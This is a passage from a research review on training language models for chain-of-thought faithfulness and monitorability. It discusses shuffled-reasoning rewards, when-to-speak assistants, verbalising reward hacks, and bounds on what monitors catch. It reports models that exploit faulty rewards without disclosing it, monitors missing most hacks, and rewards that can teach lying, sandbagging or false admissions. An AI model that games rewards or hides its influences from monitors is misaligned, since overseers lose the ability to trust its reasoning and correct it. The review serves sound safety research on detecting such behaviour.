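|---|---|---|---|
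| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.3% | 90.9% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 0.0% |

One reason is that the shuffled text usually still states the answer. But when Chen and colleagues hid every occurrence of the answer from GPT-OSS, shuffling still made little difference. Accuracy was 73.3% in the original order and 71.3% in a random one. Order mattered more for programming problems, where shuffling lowered the three models' scores by 2.5 to 9.6 points.

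These results suggest that F may often be small for capable models on mathematics. They don't show that it would be zero, because an answer can become less probable and still be the model's first choice. If F is small, CRoS could reward accidental differences in layout, since it ranks rollouts however close together they are.

CRoS could also reward a model for mentioning several possible answers and putting the right one last, because shuffling the lines would hide which one the model had settled on. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this effect when they inserted a wrong answer three times as often as the right one appeared. GPT-OSS's accuracy didn't change when the lines were in order, but fell from 90.9% to 86.3% when they were shuffled. Because CRoS counts each line as a step, a model could even split its sentences across lines so that shuffling would break them up. Yu and colleagues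 don't report either behaviour, but they trained for only 300 training steps.

A simpler reason sound reasoning may rank low is that some of its steps can come in any order. To work out 12 × 3 + 8 × 5, a model can find the 36 first or the 40 first, as long as it adds them afterwards. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) represents a solution as a graph in which each step points to the steps that need its result. Any order that respects those links is valid. Random shuffling will usually break some of them, so CRoS doesn't treat all sound reasoning as order-free. But an argument made of several independent checks has fewer links to break than a single long derivation, so it may rank lower even if the model uses every check.

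He and colleagues trained models in roughly the opposite direction. They fine-tuned three models on written solutions to logic problems, with and without extra copies whose steps they had validly reordered. The extra copies raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and each model's average gain was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Some of the gain may come from having more training examples. Still, learning that independent steps can be reordered seems to help with logic, and a reward for order sensitivity might discourage models from learning this. CRoS could avoid this conflict by comparing scrambled chains with validly reordered ones, so that the model would earn the reward only when breaking a real dependency made its answer less likely.

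## An assistant that must choose between speaking and staying silent

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on questions with a correct answer, though ProFIL included a small test on tool use. An overseer may care more about what an agent does, including when it does nothing. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) trained a model to decide when to join a group conversation and rewarded it when its reasoning changed its decision. The reward didn't measurably improve the decisions or the model's reliance on its reasoning.

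### A decision after every message

The conversations come from *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to write about 16,000 discussions among two to six people and an AI assistant. After each human message, the assistant either speaks or outputs a token that stands for silence. When it speaks, it might correct a false claim, define a term or pull several views together. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time, and in 86% of those cases nobody has addressed the assistant directly. Mendi and Bent gave these conversations to Qwen3-8B, which can run with its written reasoning on or off.

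A model that always stayed silent would be right about 87% of the time, so they used macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two actions,

F1 = 2 × correct choices of the action ÷ (times the model chose it + times it was right)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for speaking and for silence. The main test had 400 decision points, and the published error rates imply that speaking was the right choice at 38 of them. With reasoning, the untrained model spoke 100 times, 16 of them correctly, so its F1 for speaking was 32/138, or 0.23. Its F1 for silence was 0.84, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.536. The table converts the other error rates into counts in the same way.

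| Policy | Spoke when it should (of 38) | Spoke when it shouldn't (of 362) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no reasoning | 37 | 358 | 0.096 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 16 | 84 | 0.536 |
| Accuracy reward, with reasoning | 23 | 119 | 0.520 |
| Faithfulness reward, with reasoning | 20 | 92 | 0.549 |
| Direct classifier, no reasoning | 35 | 100 | 0.620 |

On this test, a model that never spoke would score 0.475, not far below the three policies that reason. Mendi and Bent treat those three as indistinguishable because their scores differ by no more than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. They report results for each seed only on another measure, but this test is too small anyway to rank policies that differ by at most seven correct interventions.

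### Better decisions or readable reasons

The direct classifier, which Mendi and Bent fine-tuned to output only the decision, did much better. It caught 35 of the 38 moments and interrupted wrongly about as often as the others. They call this a trade-off between capability and auditability, since the policy that decides best writes no reasoning for an overseer to read. When they switched the classifier's reasoning back on, its macro-F1 fell to 0.367.

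They also tried fine-tuning the decision while leaving the model's own reasoning unchanged. The model kept reasoning, but its macro-F1 dropped to 0.455 even when speaking was right as often in the training data as in normal use. To avoid teaching the model to rationalise, they had used only reasoning that already led to the right decision, so it saw no examples of correcting its mistakes.

These results don't show that reasoning makes the decisions worse. The language model that wrote each conversation also chose when the assistant would speak, and some of those choices must be arbitrary, since a correction is often just as useful one message later. A classifier trained on many labelled examples can learn that model's habits, but they aren't reasons to speak, so they wouldn't appear in a good argument for speaking. When Nama and colleagues fine-tuned direct classifiers with 4 to 70 billion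 parameters, macro-F1 stayed between 0.737 and 0.747, which suggests that the labels limit the score more than the models do.

The larger Qwen3-30B also fits the trade-off less well. Its direct classifier scored 0.713 without reasoning and 0.562 with it, but the untrained model scored only 0.494 with reasoning. Fine-tuning may therefore have improved the model's decisions in both modes, although this test had only 200 items.

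Some developers instead divide the work between components. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated gate to estimate whether the user would welcome an intervention, and uses slow reasoning only when the estimate is close to the threshold. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), a separate controller decides when to act and passes context to a language model. The model produced better suggestions this way than when it also had to decide when to act. Either design may improve the timing, but many decisions to stay silent would have no written reasons.

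### When every rollout agrees

For reinforcement learning, Mendi and Bent used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The accuracy reward was 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The faithfulness reward was

reward = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first factor is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value of dep is 1 if the model's decision after finishing its reasoning differs from the one it would have made with the reasoning cut short, and 0 otherwise. There are only two possible actions, so a right decision earns the bonus only if the model would have chosen wrongly with its reasoning cut short. A wrong decision always earns 0, unlike in the Stanford team's training, where a wrong answer could still be rewarded for causal importance.

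Suppose the assistant should correct someone's mistake, but all four rollouts in a group stay silent. The rewards are all 0, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero and the update does not discourage silence. If one rollout had spoken, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, with advantages of about +1.73 for speaking and −0.58 for each silent rollout. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while the model learns nothing from groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward.

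The dependence bonus can't help when every rollout is wrong, because it multiplies an accuracy reward of zero. When every rollout is right, the accuracy reward gives no signal either, but the bonus still can. If one of four right rollouts earns the bonus, the rewards are 1.3, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are again +1.73 for that rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. As with CRoS, GRPO magnifies the small bonus, and training makes the other three rollouts less likely even though they are correct.

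Unanimous groups are common when there are only two options. A model that makes the wrong choice 95% of the time will make it in all eight rollouts about 66% of the time. In Mendi and Bent's original training, about 15 of every 16 groups gave no signal. For comparison, *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that in ordinary reasoning training with 16 rollouts per question, every rollout was wrong in nearly 45% of groups early on and in about 35% at the end.

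Mendi and Bent attribute the failure to this, but their follow-up suggests it isn't the whole explanation. They sampled more randomly, doubled the group size to 16 and trained for 250 steps instead of 150. Only about 3 in 16 groups gave no signal, yet macro-F1 levelled off in the same range. They tracked progress on just 60 items, perhaps eight of which called for speaking, so they could have missed a modest gain.

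Reinforcement learning also failed to raise macro-F1 in a model that wrote no reasoning. When Nama and colleagues applied GRPO to a direct classifier with ordinary training batches, the model soon stopped speaking, so they balanced the batches equally between speaking and silence. The share of missed interventions then fell from 52% to about 20%, but the model interrupted more, which lowered macro-F1 from 0.740 to between 0.673 and 0.691. Mendi and Bent found a more extreme version of this trade-off when they penalised missed interventions in their reasoning model, which missed only 16% of them but spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

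*CoPlay* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a companion that watches someone play a video game and decides when to comment. If all eight rollouts stay silent when the companion should speak, the method gives the tokens that express this decision an advantage of −0.3. The companion doesn't reason in writing first, and the same fix could backfire in a model that does. Penalising only the decision would leave the written argument for silence intact and train the model to speak despite it, which would weaken the model's causal reliance on its reasoning.

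### Earning the bonus without using the content

Even with plenty of signal, the dependence bonus might reward the wrong thing. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B speaks almost every time. Disrupting the reasoning can push the model back towards this behaviour whatever the reasoning contains, and Mendi and Bent found that nearly all changed decisions went from silence to speaking. A model that correctly stays silent can therefore earn the bonus just because disrupting its reasoning makes it speak.

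Mendi and Bent also trained with a second version of the faithfulness reward, which used an empty reasoning block for the comparison. The score of 0.549 comes from this version. If an empty block has the same effect as switching the reasoning off, nearly every correct silence would have earned the bonus and almost no correct intervention would have. The version that cut the reasoning partway scored 0.500, and they used it for their later tests of faithfulness.

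They added a control with neutral filler to separate the content of the reasoning from its presence. In the untrained model, keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The filler result shows that the model changes many decisions whenever its reasoning is disrupted, so the first figure alone doesn't establish that more than a quarter of decisions depended on the missing half. The difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, which they call the *dependence gap*, estimates how much the content of the first half helps to preserve the original decision.

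Correcting the reasoning can also show whether actions depend on its content. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, steered a robot-arm model towards more accurate reasoning as it wrote. The share of correct claims about whether the arm had grasped an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm's success at its tasks hardly changed. A driving model in the same study did act differently when its reasoning was corrected. In one example, it slowed for a yellow left-turn arrow once its reasoning mentioned the arrow.

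The filler control also has a weakness, because filler isn't always neutral. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* that meaningless tokens raised accuracy by up to 13 points in some models. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits instead cut multiplication accuracy from about 90% to nearly zero, partly because the model stopped answering in the required format. If Mendi and Bent's filler had a similar effect, some of the 40.3% would come from the filler itself, and the dependence gap would overstate the role of content. Repeating the test with several kinds of filler would help check for this.

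Cutting the reasoning may also remove a sentence that states the decision. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) put mistakes into the last third of written solutions to school word problems, and a small model's accuracy fell by 76 points. After Garcia deleted the line stating the answer, the same kind of mistakes lowered accuracy by only 4 points. So a model may seem to depend on its reasoning when it mostly copies the conclusion. A reward for dependence could teach the assistant to end with "I should stay silent" and follow that line, whatever came before it.

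### When the decision becomes readable

Probe results suggest that the untrained model decides late. Before the model began reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three-quarters of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. For the direct classifier, the probe's AUROC was already 0.997 at the prompt. Probes predicted tool calls well before any reasoning, but this difference may partly reflect the text-only comparison, since some requests make the right action obvious.

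The jump at the end is weaker evidence than the low scores before it. By then the model has often written what it will do, so the probe may be detecting that stated decision. The low early scores, however, come mostly from conversations shortened to three lines. In full conversations, the probe found a modest early signal beyond what the words alone gave.

If the decision forms in the last quarter, the dependence gap misses much of the important text, because it measures only what the first half contributes. Testing the later steps would require complete reasoning with changed content.

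### Six training runs and no clear winner

Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed. The table shows each model's dependence gap. The untrained model's gap was +0.126.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With dependence bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

With one run per reward, a researcher could have found that the bonus raised the gap by 0.18 or lowered it by 0.05, depending on the seeds. Statistical tests on the individual decisions wouldn't have revealed this problem, because they show only that a particular trained model has a gap, not that the reward caused it. All six gaps were statistically significant, including the negative one.

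The models trained with the bonus did better on average, and their results were more consistent. But all six trained models had a smaller gap than the untrained one, so at best the bonus limited the drop in how much the model relied on its reasoning. Its designers had wanted to increase that reliance.

A standard power calculation gives the number of runs such comparisons need. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.05 then takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 99. Similarly, confirming the difference between these two averages would take roughly 23 runs per reward. Three runs can be enough when the effect is large. In *MLToolBench* (2026), one agent training method beat outcome rewards alone by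 20.8 points on familiar tasks, and its worst run scored higher than the best run with outcome rewards alone.

### A fairer test for agents

A bonus for dependence would first have to reward dependence on what the reasoning says. A developer could give the model two complete blocks of reasoning of similar length, one arguing for speaking and one for silence, and check whether the decision follows the argument. Because both blocks keep the format intact, the model couldn't earn the bonus just by depending on the presence of text. However, this risks training the model to follow bad arguments. Shuffling the steps, as Yu and colleagues do, would also keep the block in place without adding anything false, but short reasoning about whether to speak may have little order to disrupt. With either method, the bonus should be equally available for speaking and for silence, or it will change how often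 the model speaks.

The task would also need decisions that good reasoning can improve. If the assistant must speak when someone gets an agreed deadline wrong, anyone can check its reason for speaking, whereas the best moment to sum up a discussion is partly a matter of taste. Mendi and Bent's two human annotators chose the same reason for intervening in only 38% of the 120 cases they labelled. The test set should contain hundreds of moments when the assistant should speak. With only 38 such moments, the standard error for a policy that catches half of them is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 400 moments.

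The bonus gives GRPO something to learn from in groups where every decision is right, so it could change the model even if dep measured nothing useful. A good comparison would therefore include a third set of runs in which right decisions receive the same bonus equally often, but at random.

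## Training models to state what influenced them

Arditi and colleagues trained a loan model that mostly followed its written reasoning but never gave nationality as a reason. Some researchers therefore use text-level objectives to train models to disclose what influenced them. This training may not change how a model decides, so the model's disclosures are useful only if they remain accurate, including about influences the training didn't cover.

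### Admitting to hints before learning to exploit them

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) assumed that a model trained on a faulty reward would learn to exploit it, and tried to make the model say so in its reasoning when it did. They used *verbalisation fine-tuning* (VFT), which comes before reinforcement learning.

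They gave Llama 3.1 8B 3,352 MMLU questions, 90% of them with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They used two kinds of hint: a black square next to an option, and a wrong answer that the model seemed to have given already. If the hint changed the model's answer and the reasoning didn't say so, Claude 4 Sonnet took the model's reasoning from the plain prompt and edited it lightly, so that it gave the hinted answer because of the hint. If the hint made no difference, the researchers kept the plain reasoning. They then fine-tuned Llama on the results. (*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) later reused the rewriting instructions.)

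In one example, Llama had correctly reasoned that a state law on trade with Cuba was unconstitutional, which was option C. In its version, Claude wrote that "my initial response suggested option B" and that this was affecting the analysis, and ended with B. Llama almost never acknowledged a hint on its own, so Claude wrote nearly all the admissions that Llama learned from.

Turpin and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on another 4,210 questions. They rewarded the hinted wrong answer on the 90% of questions with hints and the correct answer on the rest. This stage used seven kinds of hint, five of them new to the model. For comparison, they also trained one model without any preparation and another that had first learned to ignore hints. The table shows averages for the five new kinds of hint. Undetected hacks are the share of all responses that follow the hint without acknowledging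 it.

| Preparation | Hints acknowledged before reinforcement learning | Hints acknowledged after | Hints followed after | Undetected hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | over 99% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | over 99% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | over 99% | 6% |

VFT made the hacking visible but did not reduce it. Teaching the model to ignore hints at first cut the share it followed from 10% to 2.5%, but training on the faulty reward completely reversed this, and the model's reasoning then almost never mentioned the hints' influence.

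The figures from before reinforcement learning suggest why the acknowledgment rate rose from 43% to 94% even though the reward depended only on the answer. At that point, the VFT model followed about one hint in ten, acknowledged 43% of those, and claimed to be influenced in about 3% of the cases where it wasn't. Responses that admitted to using a hint therefore gave the hinted answer roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 6% for other responses. GRPO rewarded the hinted answers, so it also reinforced the admissions that came with them. As with the CoT Gradient method of Jia and colleagues, the model became more open without being rewarded for it.

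That advantage disappears once the model follows every hint, with or without an admission. The two comparison models show that it can learn to do this while almost never admitting it. The admissions could then remain as text that no longer serves a purpose, and longer training might gradually remove them. Turpin and colleagues evaluated the models after 100 steps, so their results don't show whether this happens.

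### How far the admissions carry over

VFT had not included the five hints, but reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for following them. In a harder test, Turpin and colleagues left three kinds of hint out of both VFT and reinforcement learning. The VFT model still followed these hints 72% of the time, and acknowledged 74% of those it followed. Undetected hacks made up 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the model without preparation and 66% for the one that had learned to ignore hints. This is good evidence that disclosure carries over to other planted hints, though, like the training hints, these all point to one option.

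One comparison suggests that a model can be fairly open about planted hints but no more open than others about its own biases. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints 59% of the time and ordinary models only 7%. It then compares a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with an ordinary one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on decisions about applicants. Both favoured minority applicants. The reasoning model also favoured women, and the ordinary model favoured a formal writing style. Two models are too few to settle the matter.

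VFT also led the model to report influences that may not have existed. On questions without hints, it sometimes wrote that its data indicated a certain answer, or that it was biased towards one of the first options. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had made these up or was reporting a real preference for early options. They measured the problem with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hints that affected the answer and were acknowledged with the share of hints that had no effect and weren't acknowledged. Guessing scores 50%. The VFT model scored 68% before reinforcement learning and reached 77% partway through, but fell to 57% as it began to acknowledge nearly every hint. These acknowledgements were almost always accurate in this experiment, because the model followed nearly every hint, but in ordinary use acknowledging so many would cause many false alarms.

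The admissions also became less informative. Before reinforcement learning, many included both the hinted answer and the one the analysis supported. Afterwards, most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", from which an overseer can't learn what the model would otherwise have answered.

Turpin and colleagues showed that the hints caused the answers. They counted a hint as influential only if the answer changed when the hint pointed to a different option. They didn't test whether the admission had any effect on the answer. One test would be to change the C in the admission to a B, leave the prompt unchanged, and see which answer the model gives. If it still answers C, the original admission is true, but the answer came directly from the prompt.

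They also warn that VFT could backfire on harder tasks. These hints were simple enough to exploit without reasoning, but some loopholes may require a model to work out the exploit in writing. A model that has learned to discuss loopholes might find ones it would otherwise have missed.

### A reward for admitted influence

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models on a wider range of influences and made disclosure part of the reward. They built 3,810 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one has an added line. The line might supply missing evidence, suggest an answer, ask for a deliberately wrong answer (known as *sandbagging*), or give the model a reason to lie. Each pair's target is the answer or behaviour that the line favours.

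For each prompt with an added line, the model wrote four responses. A larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, judged each one in two separate calls. In one it saw only the answer and decided whether it met the target. In the other it saw only the reasoning and decided whether it gave the added line as a reason and committed to the target. The reward was

| | Reasoning admits the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
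|---|---|---|
| Answer meets the target | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't meet the target | −2 | 0 |

This penalises a model for following the added line without saying so, and for saying it will follow the line and then not doing so. However, it also rewards the model for being influenced. In one training example, Brock has broken the family treadmill, and the added line asks the model to make it sound as though he didn't. A lie scores 4 if the reasoning attributes it to this request, while an honest reply scores 0. If one of four responses is such a lie and the other three are honest, GRPO reinforces the lie and makes the honest replies less likely.

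The reward can also teach false admissions. About a third of the training pairs suggest an answer, and the suggestion is always correct. One problem asks how much is left after someone spends two-thirds of $150, and the added line tentatively suggests 50. A model that calculates 50 itself and writes that it did so loses 2 points, because its answer matches the suggestion and its reasoning doesn't credit it. If the model falsely writes that it relied on the suggestion, it gains 4 points.

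Fu and colleagues also tried two methods without this reward. Both give a frozen copy of the starting model instructions, which the trained model never sees, to explain what part the added line played, even if it played none. In the first, the copy writes responses, another model screens them, and the trained model learns to imitate those that pass. In the second, called on-policy self-distillation, the trained model writes its own reasoning and learns from the copy's predictions which words the instructions would have made more likely. Because the instructions let a model say that it rejected the line or agreed with it independently, they put less pressure on it to make false admissions.

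### Bounding what a monitor catches

To evaluate these methods, Fu and colleagues asked how often a monitor reading the reasoning would catch an answer that the added line had caused. They call this rate *causal recall*. It is hard to measure because a model might have given the same answer without the line, and researchers can't observe a single response both with and without it.

Suppose a model gives the target answer 25 times out of 100 without a hint and 85 times out of 100 with it. The hint must then have caused at least 60 of the 85. Suppose the monitor flags 51 of the 85. If all 51 are among the 60 that the hint caused, causal recall is 51/60, or 85%. But if the monitor flags all 25 of the others, it has caught only 26 of the 60, or 43%. In general, let p₀ and p₁ be the rates of target answers without and with the added line, and t the share of target answers with the line that the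 monitor flags. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

upper bound = min(1, t ÷ R)

lower bound = max(0, (t + R − 1) ÷ R)

R is the smallest share of the target answers that the line could have caused, here 60/85. The bounds hold even if the line sometimes prevents a target answer that the model would otherwise have given. The two bounds are equal when p₀ is zero, because the line must then have caused every target answer. Otherwise the data are compatible with any share between the bounds, and collecting more responses won't narrow that range.

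The upper bound is the same as a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had already proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Researchers who used it alone were therefore reporting the most favourable value their data allowed. The estimates can also be noisy. Fu and colleagues sampled eight responses with the line and eight without it for each problem in a test run, so a single response changes p₀ or p₁ by 12.5 percentage points. When Guan, Wang and colleagues released their code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), they added a filter for cases in which noise dominates the estimate.

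Here, a hint "caused" an answer only if the model would have answered differently without it. In an example like the one above, a model might use the hint in 80 of 100 cases but would have reached the same answer anyway in 20 of those 80. The hint caused the answer in only the other 60.

### Better scores from the same kinds of influence

Fu and colleagues multiplied each bound by the share of non-target responses that the monitor correctly cleared, so that a monitor couldn't score well by flagging everything. They tested on MonitorBench, an existing benchmark with twelve tasks of this kind. The table gives the lower and upper scores, out of 100, with GPT-OSS 120B as the monitor.

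| Model | Before training | Imitating the copy | Disclosure reward | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.4 to 75.9 | 78.2 to 83.0 | 83.1 to 83.8 | 72.9 to 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.3 to 73.5 | 72.3 to 75.5 | 68.4 to 74.3 | 70.3 to 74.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 36.6 to 45.8 | 50.6 to 65.3 | 61.6 to 76.3 | 45.8 to 57.2 |

Three monitors, three models and three methods gave 27 comparisons with the untrained models. The upper score rose in all 27 and the lower score in 26. The disclosure reward produced large gains for Mistral. Many of the gains for Qwen3.5-9B are only a point or two, and with one training run per method, they could be due to the random seed.

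The results also depend on which model monitors the reasoning. On science questions with a request to answer wrongly, training with the disclosure reward raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper score from 87.1 to 99.0 when GPT-OSS 120B was the monitor, but lowered it from 79.8 to 23.8 when Llama 3.3 70B was. Both monitors read the same responses. The upper and lower scores can also move in opposite directions. On logic problems with a suggested answer, on-policy self-distillation raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper score by 12.5 points and lowered its lower score by 6.2.

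None of these scores measures how often the trained models did what the added line encouraged, so we can't tell from them whether the reward made the models more willing to lie or sandbag.

A clearer admission of influence may not be more accurate, as one of the printed examples shows. The model has to market an app that is advertised as privacy-friendly but collects user data, and an added line warns that failing to promote privacy could mean fewer downloads and a missed promotion. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it would refuse to put downloads first, then recommended promoting privacy anyway. The three monitors flagged this in 1 of 12 judgements. After each kind of training, the model linked its choice to the added line, and the monitors flagged it every time. But the task already described the app as privacy-friendly, so the original model might have recommended promoting privacy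 without the added line, in which case it was right not to credit the line.

The test tasks came from different datasets than the training tasks but covered the same four types of influence. The results show that disclosure carries over to new questions, but they don't show whether it carries over to new kinds of influence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores don't establish greater faithfulness or even greater causal recall. Their bounds concern whether the added line caused the answer and whether the monitor detected it. A model that chose its answer before writing its reasoning and then truthfully explained why would score as well as one that used its reasoning to decide.

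### Telling the model what its reward favours

The studies above planted an influence in the prompt, so the model had something to quote. A model can also learn a bad habit from the reward alone. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Yan and Hewitt, sets up three such cases:

- The prompt sets a word limit, but the reward goes to responses that exceed it.
- The model has to compare a response by Gemini with one by Claude that people liked equally, but the reward favours scoring Gemini's at 0.9 and Claude's at 0.1.
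- The model has to write a correct program, but the reward goes to programs that pass some of the tests and fail others.

For each task, Yan and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Nano on the faulty reward, and trained control models on a correct one. On average, the models trained on the faulty reward exploited it in 87% of their responses, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In their reasoning, the models kept discussing the task they had been given. Some planned carefully to stay within the word limit and then wrote up to three times as much.

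A more capable monitor helped only when the reasoning contained useful clues, such as a long list of topics to cover or a draft of the faulty program. It was no better at detecting the preference for Gemini, which the reasoning rarely mentioned. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitoring was about as poor as before, so conflict between the prompt and the reward wasn't the whole problem.

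Their remedy, *Reward Description Training*, puts a description of the reward into the prompt so that the model can discuss it. During a first training run, they regularly sample responses to 50 separate questions and store the rewards. They take the five questions on which rewards varied most and show the responses to another language model, which proposes eight descriptions of what earns a high reward. They then add each description to the prompt of an untrained model and keep the one that raises its reward most. One description selected this way correctly stated that responses of more than 1,351 words received high rewards.

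They then start training again from the original model. Four of the eight rollouts for each question see the description and four don't, but the update treats all eight as responses to the plain question. Suppose the four that see the description mention it, exceed the limit and earn 1, while the others obey the limit and earn 0. In the version of GRPO used here, the advantage is just the reward minus the group average, so the first four get +0.5 and the others −0.5. The model learns both to exceed the limit and to write that the reward favours this. When all eight rollouts saw the description, nearly all of them mentioned it, so the rewards couldn't favour mentioning it.

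The table shows averages for the three models trained on each faulty reward. The intervention score, from *Monitoring Monitorability*, combines the upper bound on causal recall with the share of harmless responses that the monitor clears. The reward-intent score measures how well the monitor identifies which reward a model was trained on. It is the share of responses flagged in the models trained on the faulty reward, multiplied by the share cleared in the control models.

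| Task | Hack rate | Intervention score | Reward-intent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Gemini or Claude | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Programming | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |

Across all tasks, the share of hacks that the monitor caught rose from 18% to 85%. The models hacked almost as often as before, except that GPT-OSS 120B exceeded the word limit in 45% of its responses, down from 100%. Without that case, the average hack rate went from 85% to 84%.

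False alarms kept the scores for the Gemini task low. The control models also received descriptions of their reward, and the correct reward for this task favoured a tie whatever the quality of the responses. A plan to favour a tie regardless of quality looks suspicious in a chain of thought, so the monitor flagged models that were doing what their developers wanted. Many false alarms on programming were less serious, because a program that failed every test didn't count as a hack, even if the model had stated in its reasoning that it planned to write a faulty one.

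Unlike VFT, the method doesn't require developers to know in advance how a model will cheat. But each model learned to discuss only one reward, and the tests used new questions with that same reward, so the results don't show whether a model that has learned to admit favouring Gemini would disclose anything else. It is also unclear how often a developer would need the second training run. A developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini regardless of quality can fix the reward instead. The method would be more useful if the developer had too many training tasks to check, or couldn't easily fix the reward.

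Yan and Hewitt came closer than the other two groups to testing whether the disclosed reasoning causes the behaviour. They gave reasoning from the hacking models to the original, untrained model and let it write the output. On programming, reasoning from description training led it to hack 58% of the time, compared with 30% for reasoning from ordinary training. On the word limit, excluding GPT-OSS 120B, the rates were about the same (86% and 89%). The ordinary reasoning never mentioned a reward for length, but it listed so many topics that the untrained model also wrote too much, which shows that reasoning can lead a model to hack without disclosing the hack.

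This experiment shows how the text affects an untrained model, but the trained model might exceed the limit regardless of what it wrote. Researchers could test this by giving the trained model reasoning from a control model and checking whether it still hacks.

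## Rewarding reasoning from which a reader can predict the answer

A judge that rewards disclosure has to decide whether a sentence counts as an admission. Other text-level objectives give the reasoning to a second model and check what that model can predict from it. The Stanford team's SR score does this for the question the first model has just answered. In a stricter test, like the one Lewis-Lim and colleagues used, the second model has to predict how the first model would answer a different question.

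### Predicting the answer to an altered question

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Hase and Potts, uses pairs of questions. In the main version, the two questions are identical except that one contains a hint. Another language model, the *simulator*, receives the hinted question and the trained model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the trained model would answer without the hint. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every question has only two options, so predicting the answer amounts to predicting whether the hint changed it.

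One question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. In the hinted version, a code comment marks "four times as much" as correct. GPT-OSS 120B answers "four times" with the comment and "twice" without it. Before training, the model wrote only that "four times" was correct in its reasoning on the hinted question, which gave the simulator no reason to predict a different answer without the comment. After training, the model worked out that the force would double, noted that the comment "seems wrong physically", and decided to follow it anyway. It still got the hinted question wrong, but the simulator could now use its reasoning to predict "twice" for the unhinted question.

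The model also loses the reward for false admissions. If it would have answered "four times" even without the comment but said the comment caused its answer, the simulator would wrongly predict "twice" for the prompt without the comment. The model could earn the disclosure reward that Fu and colleagues used by making such a claim.

When the simulator fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator succeeds. If the hint changed the answer, the copy has to argue for the unhinted answer and then write that it is switching because of the hint. The training loss is

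loss = −R × ln p(good response) − 0.4 × R × ln(1 − p(bad response))

A response is good if its reasoning let the simulator predict correctly, and bad otherwise. The weight R is 5 when seeing the reasoning as well as the answer changes whether the simulator is right. Simulators rarely guess from the answer alone that a hint mattered, so the heavily weighted good responses are mostly ones that follow the hint. Training on them teaches the model to follow hints as well as mention them. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate of following hints roughly constant in large models, while a higher weight could raise it.

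The simulator's score was the geometric mean of the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. A simulator that correctly identifies 90% of influenced answers and 40% of uninfluenced ones scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. For GPT-OSS 120B, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

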